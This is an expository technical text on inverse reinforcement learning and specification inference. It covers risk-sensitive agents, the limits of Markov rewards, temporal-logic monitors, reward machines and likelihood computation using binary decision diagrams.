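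| Explanation | Share of gambles now | After the agent learns that the chance is 0.5 | If the chance rises to 0.9 and the agent knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize is worth 2 | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| The prize is worth 4, but the agent believes the chance is 0.25 | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| The prize is worth 4, but the agent is cautious | 50% | 50% | 92% |

An observer can detect the false belief by telling the agent the true odds, and the caution by changing the odds. An observer who sees only the original choice cannot tell these agents apart, and will conclude that the prize is worth 2 if they assume the agent has accurate beliefs and no caution.

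Caution resembles a false belief because the rule in this example is a *coherent risk measure*, which values a gamble at its worst average over some set of probability distributions. The cautious agent therefore chooses as if the odds were worse than it knows them to be. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues used such measures to model the demonstrator in *Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning via coherent risk models* (2017), and *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) belongs to the same line of work. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead uses prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and fits the parameters of the agent's value function to its behaviour. Such a method can find only the attitudes to risk that its model allows.

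### Irrationality and the limits of simplicity

Behaviour can also depart from maximising expected reward for reasons other than false beliefs and caution. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without assuming any particular kind of error. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*, which includes all of the agent's biases. The observer knows the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward. Every reward is compatible with the policy, because some planner turns that reward into the observed policy.

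The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that this favours the wrong answers. Three absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.
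- The agent gets a reward for each action it takes, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for each action it takes, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any correct explanation already contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three absurd explanations, so none of them needs to be much longer than the simplest correct explanation.

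The paper argues, but does not prove, that a sensible account of human preferences is probably much longer. Such an account would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so the policy alone does not determine these details.

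The other main result does not depend on that argument. If a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, so do the opposite reward and a planner that acts as if its reward were reversed. In the two-action example, the agent may value G at 1.83 and pursue it, or value it at −1.83 and systematically pick the actions it should avoid. The programs for these two explanations have almost the same length, so a simplicity prior gives them nearly equal weight.

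Observing the agent in more environments does not remove this ambiguity unless the observer also assumes something about how the agent plans, because the backwards planner minimises its reward in every environment. If the observer assumes the agent is soft-optimal, the agent cannot want the opposite of what its behaviour suggests, and it cannot want nothing unless it chooses uniformly at random. The agent's behaviour could still be explained by a reward for taking its usual actions, but observing it in a second environment can rule that out.

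Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they define what counts as approximately rational and cannot be inferred from observation alone. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman assumed particular kinds of bias, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with preferences. A 2019 approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

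Using tasks with known goals to learn how an agent plans also requires a normative assumption. If the observer knows that a player wants to land between the flags, successful landings rule out a planner that always picks the worst action for its goal. But the observer still has to assume that the player plans the same way when the goal is unknown, which would be false for someone who is careless in practice rounds and careful when it matters.

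## Representing goals that depend on history

Most of the rewards considered so far depend only on what the agent is doing now, but many goals also depend on what it did earlier. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that must reach a yellow tile to recharge, without touching red tiles, which are lava. If the robot gets wet on a blue tile, which is water, it must dry off on a brown tile before recharging.

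A reward that depends only on the current tile cannot express this last rule. We can see this by giving each colour a fixed reward and comparing four walks that end on yellow.

| First tile | Second tile | Last tile | Follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Brown | Yellow | Yes |
| Brown | Blue | Yellow | No |
| Brown | Plain | Yellow | Yes |
| Blue | Plain | Yellow | No |

Without discounting, the first two walks have the same total reward because they contain the same tiles. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the first walk beats the second by $(1-\gamma)(r_{\text{blue}} - r_{\text{brown}})$, so blue must be worth more than brown. But the third walk beats the fourth by $r_{\text{brown}} - r_{\text{blue}}$, so brown must be worth more than blue. The same argument rules out rewards for individual moves if the robot has to return to the same plain tile after each coloured one.

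In a world without chance, a robot with a fixed starting point could plan its route in advance and follow it without remembering anything else. But if the robot can slip into the water, it may reach the same tile at the same time wet in one run and dry in another, so it needs to know its history to decide whether to head for brown or yellow.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the present state and action, and possibly on the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. They considered three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of traces of a fixed length. The rankings need not compare every pair. Every policy is deterministic and depends only on the state. A reward captures a task if the values it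 produces from the starting state agree with the set or ranking.

They prove that for each kind of description, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures. Their counterexample has two states, left and right, and two actions. The agent must use a different action in each state. Let $r_{L1}$ be the reward for action 1 in the left state, and so on. If the agent visits left and then right, the totals satisfy

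$$(r_{L1} + \gamma r_{R2}) + (r_{L2} + \gamma r_{R1}) = (r_{L1} + \gamma r_{R1}) + (r_{L2} + \gamma r_{R2})$$

The left side adds up the values of the two good traces, and the right side those of the two bad ones. The sums are equal, so the good traces cannot both be worth more than both bad ones. Abel and colleagues show that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not help.

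A Markov reward can't express "always move in the same direction" for a similar reason. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward exactly when each state has a list of optimal actions and the set consists of every policy that chooses only from these lists. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then north and east are on the list for every tile, so a policy that switches between them is also optimal.

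Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards failed to capture some of the sets, and they failed more often when the acceptable policies differed more. People's goals are not random sets of policies, so the experiment doesn't show how often Markov rewards fail to capture real goals. For any given task and finite environment, a linear program can find a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists.

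Some of these failures are due more to how the task is described than to rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of counterexample. In one, the task requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Policies that differ only in that state produce the same histories, so Bowling and colleagues do not accept a preference between them as a goal. The two-action task is the other kind, and adding information to the state solves it. If the state includes the agent's previous action, a reward of 1 for each change of action captures the task. For "always move in the same direction", the state can include the first direction the agent took.

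Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$ and the agent maximises its expected value. We can then define the reward for a step $t$ that follows history $h$ as $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. When we add these rewards along a trace, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole trace minus that of the empty one. Any goal of this kind is therefore a sum of rewards, provided each reward can depend on the whole history so far.

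For a Markov reward to be enough, the preferences must also satisfy a further axiom. It says that adding a step $t$ to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on the step. The utilities then have the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The drying rule violates this axiom. A dry robot can go to yellow, go to brown and then yellow, or never recharge, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0. If the robot steps on blue first, the utilities become 0, 1 and 0. The difference between the first and third falls from 1 to 0, which requires $\gamma(t) = 0$, but the difference between the second and third stays at 1, which requires $\gamma(t) = 1$. Therefore, even a discount factor that varies from step to step cannot replace the missing memory.

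### Adding the past to the state

The most direct solution is to make the whole history part of the state, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call *unrolling* the environment. A state of the unrolled model is a sequence $\xi_n = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, a_{n-1}, s_n)$. After action $a_n$, it becomes the same sequence with $a_n$ and the next tile added, and the probability of this is still

$$\Pr(\xi_{n+1} \mid \xi_n, a_n) = \Pr(s_{n+1} \mid s_n, a_n)$$

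The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the value the goal assigns to the complete trace. The soft Bellman equations then apply unchanged, since the reward now depends only on the current state.

Unrolling works for any goal over traces of a fixed length, so the observer doesn't need to know what the agent remembers. But the possible histories form a tree that branches at every choice and every chance event. With four actions and two chance outcomes per action, each step multiplies the number of branches by eight, so after ten steps the tree has $8^{10}$ leaves, or about 1.07 billion. This exponential growth is known as the *curse of history*.

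A more compact option is to store only the memory that the goal needs. For the drying rule, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use two bits, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has ever recharged while wet. Each state is then a tile plus these two bits, and the reward is Markov again.

*Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (2013) calls the result an expanded MDP and warns that constructing one by hand can be very difficult. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) calls it an extended MDP and identifies the main question as how to add as little as possible to the state, because the size of the state space affects how hard the MDP is to solve. Two bits have four possible values, but the drying rule needs only three, because once the robot has recharged while wet, it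 has permanently broken the rule and whether it is wet now makes no difference.

### Formulas and monitors

Temporal logic can express the same rule without listing any states. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use three operators that refer to the past. $H\,a$ means that $a$ has held at every step so far, $P\,a$ means that $a$ has held at least once, and $a\,S\,b$ means that $a$ has held ever since $b$ last did. The drying rule becomes

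$$H\big((\text{yellow} \wedge P\,\text{blue}) \Rightarrow (\neg\text{blue}\;S\;\text{brown})\big)$$

Whenever the robot is on yellow and has previously been on blue, it has been on brown since it was last on blue.

A program can track this formula with one bit for each operator. The bit for $P$ turns on at the first blue tile and stays on. The bit for $S$ turns on at a brown tile and off at a blue one. The bit for $H$ starts on and turns off permanently the first time the agent breaks the rule. The three bits have eight possible combinations, but again only three situations matter: dry, wet and rule broken. A mechanical translation can therefore add more memory than necessary.

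Researchers in planning have proposed several translations of this kind. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) extends a temporal logic of the future to express rewards, and presents a translation designed for search algorithms that can stop at any time with a usable answer. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gretton, Price and Thiébaux, 2012) implements several methods in one system and identifies problem features that favour one method over another. All these methods start with a reward that someone has already written down.

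A *deterministic finite automaton*, or DFA, makes the remaining memory explicit. It has a finite set of states, an initial state, a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol, and a set of accepting states. In this example, the symbols are colours, and a *labelling function* $L$ gives the colour of each tile. The DFA for the robot's complete task, which is to recharge, avoid lava and follow the drying rule, needs five states.

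| Current state | Next tile blue | Next tile brown | Next tile yellow | Next tile red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Wet | Dry | Dry, charged | Failed |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Failed | Failed |
| Dry, charged | Wet, charged | Dry, charged | Dry, charged | Failed |
| Wet, charged | Wet, charged | Dry, charged | Failed | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A plain tile leaves the state unchanged. The robot starts dry, and the automaton accepts a trace if it ends in one of the two charged states. The automaton runs alongside the environment as a *monitor* of the task.

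Every task specification for traces of a fixed length has a monitor, because a finite automaton can recognise any finite set, but the monitor may be large. For example, suppose each tile is plain or one of four colours, and the last five tiles have to repeat the first five in order. After five steps, the monitor needs a different state for each of the $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible sequences. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that in the worst case the monitor is the unrolled tree itself.

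### Reward machines

A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that outputs rewards. Shehab and colleagues define it with two functions of the machine's current state $u$ and the label $\ell$. The function $\delta_u(u, \ell)$ gives the machine's next state, and $\delta_r(u, \ell)$ gives the reward. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) describes a version in which each machine state selects a reward function, so the reward can also depend on the action and on the environment's previous and next states.

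The differences in utility described above can turn any monitor into a reward machine. In the robot's task, the machine gives a reward of 1 when the robot first recharges correctly, −1 if it later fails, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the rewards total 1 for every successful trace and 0 for every other trace.

Reward machines can also express goals that have no single moment of success. Shehab and colleagues use an example from earlier work in which an agent has to patrol four rooms in a fixed order. A reward machine can give a reward of 1 for each completed round, so that three rounds are worth more than two. A DFA would need a fixed threshold, such as at least three rounds. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) note in *Reward Machines* that the machines have the expressive power of regular languages, which includes sequences, loops and conditions. Like DFAs, they cannot count without limit.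 If a robot must visit blue exactly as often as brown, a 21-state monitor can track the difference for ten steps, but no finite machine can do this for traces of every length.

### The product of environment and monitor

To plan for a goal with memory, the agent has to keep track of both its position in the environment and the state of the monitor. The *product* of the two is an MDP whose states are pairs $(s, u)$. Its transition rule, in the notation of Shehab and colleagues, is

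$$\Pr(s', u' \mid s, u, a) = \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[u' = \delta_u(u, L(s'))\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the monitor moves to $u'$ when it reads the label of the new tile, and 0 otherwise, so all the randomness comes from the environment. With a reward machine, the reward for the transition is $\delta_r(u, L(s'))$. With a DFA, the reward is 1 if the trace ends in an accepting state.

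Suppose the robot is directly below a yellow tile, with a blue tile to its left. When it tries to move up, it slips left with probability 1/32 and reaches the pair (blue tile; wet), whether it started dry or wet. With probability 31/32 it moves up, reaching (yellow tile; dry, charged) if it was dry and (yellow tile; failed) if it was wet. The action has the same physical effect in both cases, but only the dry robot should take it.

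For a task with a deadline, the observer also has to record the time. On an eight-by-eight grid with four actions and ten steps, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia calculate that a table for the product needs $10 \times 8 \times 8 \times 4 = 2{,}560$ entries for each monitor state. The table for the five-state monitor therefore needs 12,800 entries.

| | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves of the full tree, with two chance outcomes per action | 1,073,741,824 | About $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ |
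| Entries in the product for each monitor state | 2,560 | 5,120 |
| Entries in the product with five monitor states | 12,800 | 25,600 |

If the observer stores one value for each history and possible next action, the number of entries differs from the number of leaves. The ten-step tree needs about 614 million entries, 48,000 times as many as the product with five monitor states. The product is smaller because it treats histories alike when they lead to the same tile and monitor state at the same time. The saving depends on the monitor staying small as the traces get longer. A compressed graph called a binary decision diagram can save more space by merging repeated parts of the calculation.

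### What "probabilistic automaton" means

In the specification-inference papers, this name means an MDP without its reward, but other researchers use it for different machines whose definitions can look almost identical.

Michael Rabin introduced the probabilistic automaton in 1963. It reads a word letter by letter and moves to a random next state after each letter. The probability that it accepts the word is the probability that it ends in an accepting state. If we treat actions as letters, the automaton is an MDP with a set of accepting states instead of a reward, and a word is a plan that the agent carries out without looking at the results. On the two-by-two windy grid, with yellow as the accepting state, the automaton accepts "right, down" with probability 7/8 and "down, down" with probability zero. The acceptance probabilities of different words don't have to add up to 1, since each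 describes a separate experiment.

In a *probabilistic DFA*, by contrast, the symbols are random. Each state has a probability for each possible next symbol and for stopping, and the symbol determines the next state. The probabilities of all the words the machine can generate add up to 1 if it is certain to stop eventually. An environment and an agent's policy together work the same way if each action and the state that follows it count as one symbol. In state $s$, the symbol $(a, s')$ has probability $\pi(a \mid s)\Pr(s' \mid s, a)$. The likelihood an observer uses to score a goal is therefore the probability that such a machine would generate the trace.

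In Roberto Segala's probabilistic automata, developed in the 1990s to verify randomised distributed systems, a state can have several random transitions with the same action name, and the model gives no probabilities for choosing between them. For example, "right" could have one distribution over next states for calm days and another for windy days, without any probability of wind. In the simple form, each transition has one action name and a distribution over next states. If every state also has at most one transition for each action, the automaton is an MDP without its reward.

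A deterministic Rabin automaton accepts or rejects infinite sequences and contains no probabilities. Kasenberg and Scheutz combined such automata with an MDP to find temporal-logic goals. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia report that calculations on the resulting product are slow even when the MDP has only two states and two actions.

### Choosing the memory before knowing the goal

Once the monitor is known, an automaton and an expanded MDP contain the same information about the goal. The product of the environment and the monitor is an expanded MDP. Conversely, if an expanded MDP updates its memory deterministically from the labels and its success condition depends only on the final memory, that memory is an automaton. For example, the two bits for the drying rule form an automaton with four states, one more than necessary. A planner could use either representation and find the same policy.

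In inference, however, the observer doesn't know the goal. To apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to an expanded MDP, the observer would have to choose the memory first, but, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia stress, cannot know in advance which parts of the history will matter. Unrolling avoids the choice but brings back the curse of history.

A reasonable guess about what the robot remembers can fail even if it allows plenty of memory. Suppose the observer adds one bit for each of the four colours to record whether the robot has visited it. This gives 16 possible memories, more than three times the number of states in the correct monitor. But the bits don't record the order of visits, and a robot that has visited both blue and brown may be wet or dry, depending on which it visited last. An agent that uses only these bits and its present tile therefore cannot know whether to recharge.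 The observer would see the robot sometimes go to yellow and sometimes to brown in what looks like the same situation, and might attribute the difference to noise.

An observer who searches over automata or formulas instead compares different memories as part of the inference. Each candidate goal comes with its own monitor, and the observer builds a separate product for each candidate. The hypothesis class can therefore include many kinds of memory without the observer tracking them all at once. The observer still needs the right labels. If the robot cares about a difference between tiles that are all labelled plain, no automaton that reads colours can represent its goal.

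### Combining goals

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are the 0-or-1 rewards of two task specifications. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues combine them with simple rules:

- $\min(A, B)$ requires both tasks.
- $\max(A, B)$ requires at least one.
- $\max(1 - A, B)$ requires $B$ whenever $A$ happens.

The combined automaton runs the monitors in parallel and tracks the state of each. For the robot's task, it combines a two-state monitor for lava, a two-state monitor for recharging and a three-state monitor for the drying rule. This gives $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ states, but merging all the states in which the robot has failed into one leaves the five in the table.

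Adding two rewards together is less predictable because the robot's choice depends on their relative sizes. Suppose one route always reaches yellow but crosses lava, while another avoids lava but reaches yellow in time with probability 0.6. If reaching yellow is worth $w$ and avoiding lava is worth 1, the first route has an expected reward of $w$ and the second $0.6\,w + 1$, so the robot crosses the lava if $w$ is greater than 2.5. If the robot instead gets a reward of 1 only for doing both, the expected rewards are 0 and 0.6, so it takes the second route and nobody has to choose a weight.

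Other methods combine the policies or values of soft-optimal agents. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues object that these methods guarantee only a limit on how far the result falls short of optimising both rewards, so the agent may still break a safety rule that one of the rewards was meant to enforce. A joint specification avoids this problem for every trace it accepts, but once the robot can no longer succeed, all its options have a value of zero. A wet robot with too little time left to dry off and recharge has no reason to stay out of the lava, and in the maximum causal entropy model it would act at random.

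### The robot and the lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show that a learned reward can fail after a small change to the map. They remove the water and drying tiles and use maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to assign rewards to the remaining tiles. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximises the learned reward avoids the lava and recharges. When they remove one recharge tile and keep the reward and discount factor the same, the agent goes through the lava to reach another recharge tile, although a safe route exists. This path still violates the specification "reach yellow without touching red", where yellow tiles are recharge tiles and red tiles are lava.

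A Markov reward can express the task in this example exactly, on either map, so the fault does not lie in Markov rewards as such. If the episode ends at the first yellow or red tile, with a reward of 1 for yellow, 0 for red and no discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of success.

A simple calculation shows the effect of scale and discounting. Suppose recharging is worth 1 and ends the episode, and touching lava costs $L$. A short cut reaches the recharge tile in three steps but crosses lava on the second, while the safe route takes seven steps. The short cut is worth $\gamma^3 - L\gamma^2$ and the safe route $\gamma^7$, so the agent enters the lava if

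$$L < \gamma - \gamma^5$$

| Discount factor | Largest penalty at which the lava is still tempting |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |

With a penalty of 0.4, the agent enters the lava at a discount factor of 0.69 but not at any of the other three. With a penalty of 1, it stays out at every discount factor, however long the detour is, because the prize is never worth more than the penalty when the agent reaches the lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that other discount factors would avoid the failure, but object that adjusting them by hand defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. Vazquez-Chanlatte later gives a conflicting account of the same example, in which 0.69 is the probability that the episode ends at each step. This would correspond to a discount factor of 0.31.

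The demonstrations may not have contained enough information to determine the size of the penalty. If a recharge tile is easy to reach by a safe path, an optimal agent avoids the lava whether the penalty is large or small. The size matters only when the nearest recharge tile disappears and the lava becomes a shortcut. This problem of transferring a learned reward to a new environment also arises when the reward depends on history.

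The comparison also favours the specification, because the reward was learned, whereas the robot in the experiment already has the instruction to recharge and avoid lava and learns only the drying rule from demonstrations. An observer who had to infer the whole task might not find out that lava mattered either, if the demonstrators never had a reason to cross it. A specification does remove the need to choose a penalty. If it includes "avoid red", no short cut through the lava can be worthwhile, whatever the discount factor.

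Vazquez-Chanlatte describes a specification as a classification of behaviour into good and bad that does not depend on the dynamics. The dynamics determine only how risky each way of succeeding is. For example, a robot that can slip may prefer a longer path that stays away from lava. He adds that the classification can be wrong, and that two observers must describe what they see in the same terms. If the lava in a new environment is orange, a rule to avoid red tiles will no longer keep the robot away from it.

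A reward designed with full knowledge of the task can also fail when the environment changes. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a reward that is sure to capture the task.

### Degrees of success

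A task specification cannot rank two successful traces, or two failures. Suppose recharging while dry is worth 1, recharging while wet 0.5 and not recharging 0. No set of acceptable traces can express these values, because a wet recharge must count either as a success, equal to a dry one, or as a failure, equal to not recharging. A reward machine can assign the three values directly.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues say that a specification cannot express the goal "run as fast as possible", but they suggest that "win the race" can often replace it. If a runner has a 5% chance of losing at each step before the finish, the chance of winning is 60% for a runner who finishes in 10 steps and 46% for one who takes 15. This risk of losing gives the runner a reason to hurry. Without an opponent or a deadline, any speed that eventually reaches the finish would be equally good.

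An observer could imitate the half-value of a wet recharge by adding a coin toss to the model and counting the recharge as a success only if the coin lands on heads. This works for any goal whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. However, the coin is not part of the real environment, and the observer must already know the utility to choose the coin's odds.

Some preferences cannot be expressed even by rewards that depend on the whole history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no Markov reward can make the only optimal policy. Letting the reward depend on history does not help, because whenever a random mixture of moves maximises expected reward, each move in the mixture also maximises it. A soft-optimal agent would play the three moves equally often if they had the same value, but its randomness would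 come from the model of choice, not the goal.

A reward that depends on history can only partly represent an aversion to variance. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. It maximises its average total minus a penalty for variance. If the two first rewards are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1. The agent prefers the second policy if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. To follow this policy, it has to remember the first reward. If the state includes that reward, an ordinary reward function can make the same policy optimal, but this reproduces the agent's behaviour only in this problem. The variance of a gamble depends on all its possible results together, so in general no way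 of assigning a number to each history gives the same preferences over every gamble.

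## Computing how well a task specification explains behaviour

To compare candidate specifications, an observer must calculate how probable the demonstrations would be if the agent were trying to satisfy each one. A short formula needs only two success rates, but it models the agent as too optimistic about chance, as in the example of the gamble. A longer calculation uses maximum causal entropy to plan through the whole tree of possible events, and it stays manageable because a compressed graph can replace the tree.

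### A formula with two success rates

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues presented the short formula at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. They start from maximum entropy over traces, with each trace weighted by its chance events. Let $\varphi(\xi)$ be 1 if the trace $\xi$ satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise, let $w(\xi)$ be the product of its transition probabilities, and let $\beta$ be the rationality coefficient. Then

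$$P(\xi) = w(\xi)\,\frac{e^{\beta\varphi(\xi)}}{Z}$$

The exponential has only two possible values, $e^\beta$ for a success and 1 for a failure. If $W_1$ is the total weight of all successful traces and $W_0$ that of all failures, the probabilities add up to 1 when $Z = e^\beta W_1 + W_0$. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $p$. Then

$$p = \frac{e^\beta W_1}{Z}, \qquad 1-p = \frac{W_0}{Z}$$

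An agent that picks every action at random produces $\xi$ with probability $w(\xi)/(W_1+W_0)$ and succeeds with probability $q = W_1/(W_1+W_0)$. Substituting these into the first formula removes $\beta$ and $Z$:

$$P(\xi) = P_{\text{random}}(\xi) \times \begin{cases} p/q & \text{if } \xi \text{ succeeds} \\ (1-p)/(1-q) & \text{if } \xi \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

The modelled agent therefore behaves like a random one, except that successes are more common by a fixed factor. The probability of the trace under random behaviour is the same for every specification, so it cancels when the observer compares them. For $m$ demonstrations of which $N$ succeed, the log-likelihood relative to random behaviour is

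$$N \ln\frac{p}{q} + (m-N)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The observer can estimate $p$ as $N/m$. The average score per demonstration is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one with the agent's success rate and one with the random agent's.

Suppose nine out of ten demonstrations satisfy a candidate specification. If random actions satisfy it 10% of the time, the score is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln(1/9) \approx 1.76$ per demonstration. If they satisfy it 80% of the time, the score is only $0.9\ln 1.125 + 0.1\ln 0.5 \approx 0.04$. Scores are in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

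| Success rate of random actions | Nats per demonstration | Odds against random behaviour after ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.82 | $4 \times 10^{16}$ to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 43 million to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 40 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.4 to 1 |

Vazquez-Chanlatte interprets the score as measuring how atypical the demonstrations would be of random behaviour. A random agent with a 10% success rate would succeed in at least nine of ten attempts about nine times in a billion. With an 80% success rate, it would do so 38% of the time.

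The first row of the table also shows the danger of choosing too narrow a specification. Removing traces from a specification without losing any demonstrated successes lowers its random success rate and raises its score. The narrowest specification that contains those successes therefore scores highest, and only a prior or a restricted set of candidates can prevent this.

The random success rate is the only part that takes much computation. Simulation gives a rough estimate, but if the rate is one in a million, a million random runs would contain only about one success. Exact calculation is very hard in general. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used a binary decision diagram to count the successful combinations of actions and chance events, which took an average of 0.4 seconds per candidate in their grid world.

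### Why the demonstrator must do better than chance

The candidate with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$ has an opposite, which counts every failure as a success. One demonstration in ten satisfies the opposite, and random actions satisfy it 90% of the time. Its score is $0.1\ln(1/9) + 0.9\ln 9$, which is again 1.76, because the formula measures how far the agent's success rate is from chance, whether above or below it.

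Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by assuming the demonstrator does at least as well as a random agent. Any candidate with $p < q$ gets probability zero, which rules out the opposite. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

The tie arises because the observer estimates a separate success rate for each candidate. If the observer instead assumed in advance a 90% success rate for every candidate, the opposite would score zero. Random actions already satisfy it 90% of the time, so the modelled agent would just act randomly.

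### What the formula makes of a failure

The factor for a failure, $(1-p)/(1-q)$, is below 1 whenever the agent does better than chance. A failed demonstration therefore counts against the task the agent was attempting, no matter how well the agent chose its moves.

On the two-by-two windy grid, the task is to reach yellow in two steps without touching red. A random agent goes right with probability 1/2, avoids the wind with probability 7/8 and then goes down with probability 1/2, so it succeeds 22% of the time. Suppose the demonstrator succeeds 70% of the time. In one demonstration it goes right, which is the better move, but the wind blows it onto red. Under the formula, this trace is only $0.3/0.78 = 0.38$ times as probable as under random behaviour.

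The formula also predicts that an agent going right will meet the wind only 3% of the time, instead of 12.5%, which is the same distortion as in the gamble.

### Planning through the tree

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid the distortion by unrolling the environment into a tree and applying maximum causal entropy to it. The tree alternates between *decision nodes*, where the agent picks an action, and *chance nodes*, where the environment determines the result. Each leaf is a complete trace and has the value $\beta$ if the trace succeeds and 0 if it fails. The observer works backwards from the leaves, taking the softened maximum at each decision node and the average at each chance node.

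For the two-by-two grid, a rationality coefficient of 2.66 gives these values:

| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the plain tile, one move left | $\ln(e^{2.66} + e^0)$ | 2.73 |
| Decision on the red tile, one move left | $\ln(e^0 + e^0)$ | 0.69 |
| Chance after "right" from the start | $7/8 \times 2.73 + 1/8 \times 0.69$ | 2.47 |
| Chance after "down" from the start | Always leads to red | 0.69 |

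At the start, the agent therefore moves right with probability $e^{2.47}/(e^{2.47}+e^{0.69}) = 0.86$, and from the plain tile it moves down with probability 0.93. Its success rate is $0.86 \times 7/8 \times 0.93 = 0.70$, as required.

The observer finds the coefficient of 2.66 by bisection, which works because a larger coefficient always means a higher success rate. With a coefficient of 2 the agent succeeds 60% of the time, which is too low, and with 4 it succeeds 81% of the time, which is too high. The midpoint, 3, gives 74%, which is also too high, so the coefficient lies between 2 and 3. Halving the original range twenty times would determine it to within about two millionths. No coefficient can raise the success rate above 87.5%, because the wind makes even a perfect agent fail one time in eight.

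The unlucky demonstration is now evidence for the task. The agent chose "right", which has a probability of 0.86 under the task and 0.5 under random behaviour. After it landed on red, both moves were equally useless, so its second move is not evidence either way. The trace is therefore 1.7 times as probable under the task as under random behaviour.

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) suggests setting the target success rate by hand when there are few demonstrations and estimating it from the data when there are many. Once the target is fixed, the specific values at the leaves no longer affect the policy. Rewards of 10 for success and 5 for failure would lead to the same policy as 1 and 0, because the bisection would find a different coefficient to compensate.

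### Turning actions and chance into bits

The tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, but much of it is repetitive. On the two-by-two grid, for example, every path that lands on red fails, whatever happens next. A binary decision diagram (BDD) exploits this repetition, but it only takes yes-or-no inputs, so the observer first has to encode actions and chance events as bits.

Choosing among four actions takes two bits. A slip with probability 1/32 takes five fair random bits, and happens when all five are zero. Each step therefore uses seven bits and ten steps use 70, so the specification becomes a function that gives 1 or 0 for each of the $2^{70}$ possible combinations of bits.

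Some probabilities can't be represented exactly by a fixed number of coin flips. Five coins can approximate 1/3 as 11/32, an error of about 0.01, and ten coins reduce the error to 0.0003. Another method gets exactly 1/3 by flipping two coins and discarding one of the four results. The diagram then needs a third kind of leaf for invalid combinations, and the calculation excludes any branch that leads to one. The same method works when the number of actions is not a power of two.

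Splitting choices into bits leaves the values unchanged. The softened maximum of four numbers equals the softened maximum of two softened maxima, because $\ln(e^a + e^b + e^c + e^d)$ is the same however the terms are grouped. Similarly, averaging over two fair coin flips in turn gives the average of all four results.

### Compressing the tree

Two rules turn the tree into a BDD:

1. If both branches of a node lead to identical parts of the graph, remove the node.
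2. If two parts of the graph are identical, keep one copy and redirect the arrows to it.

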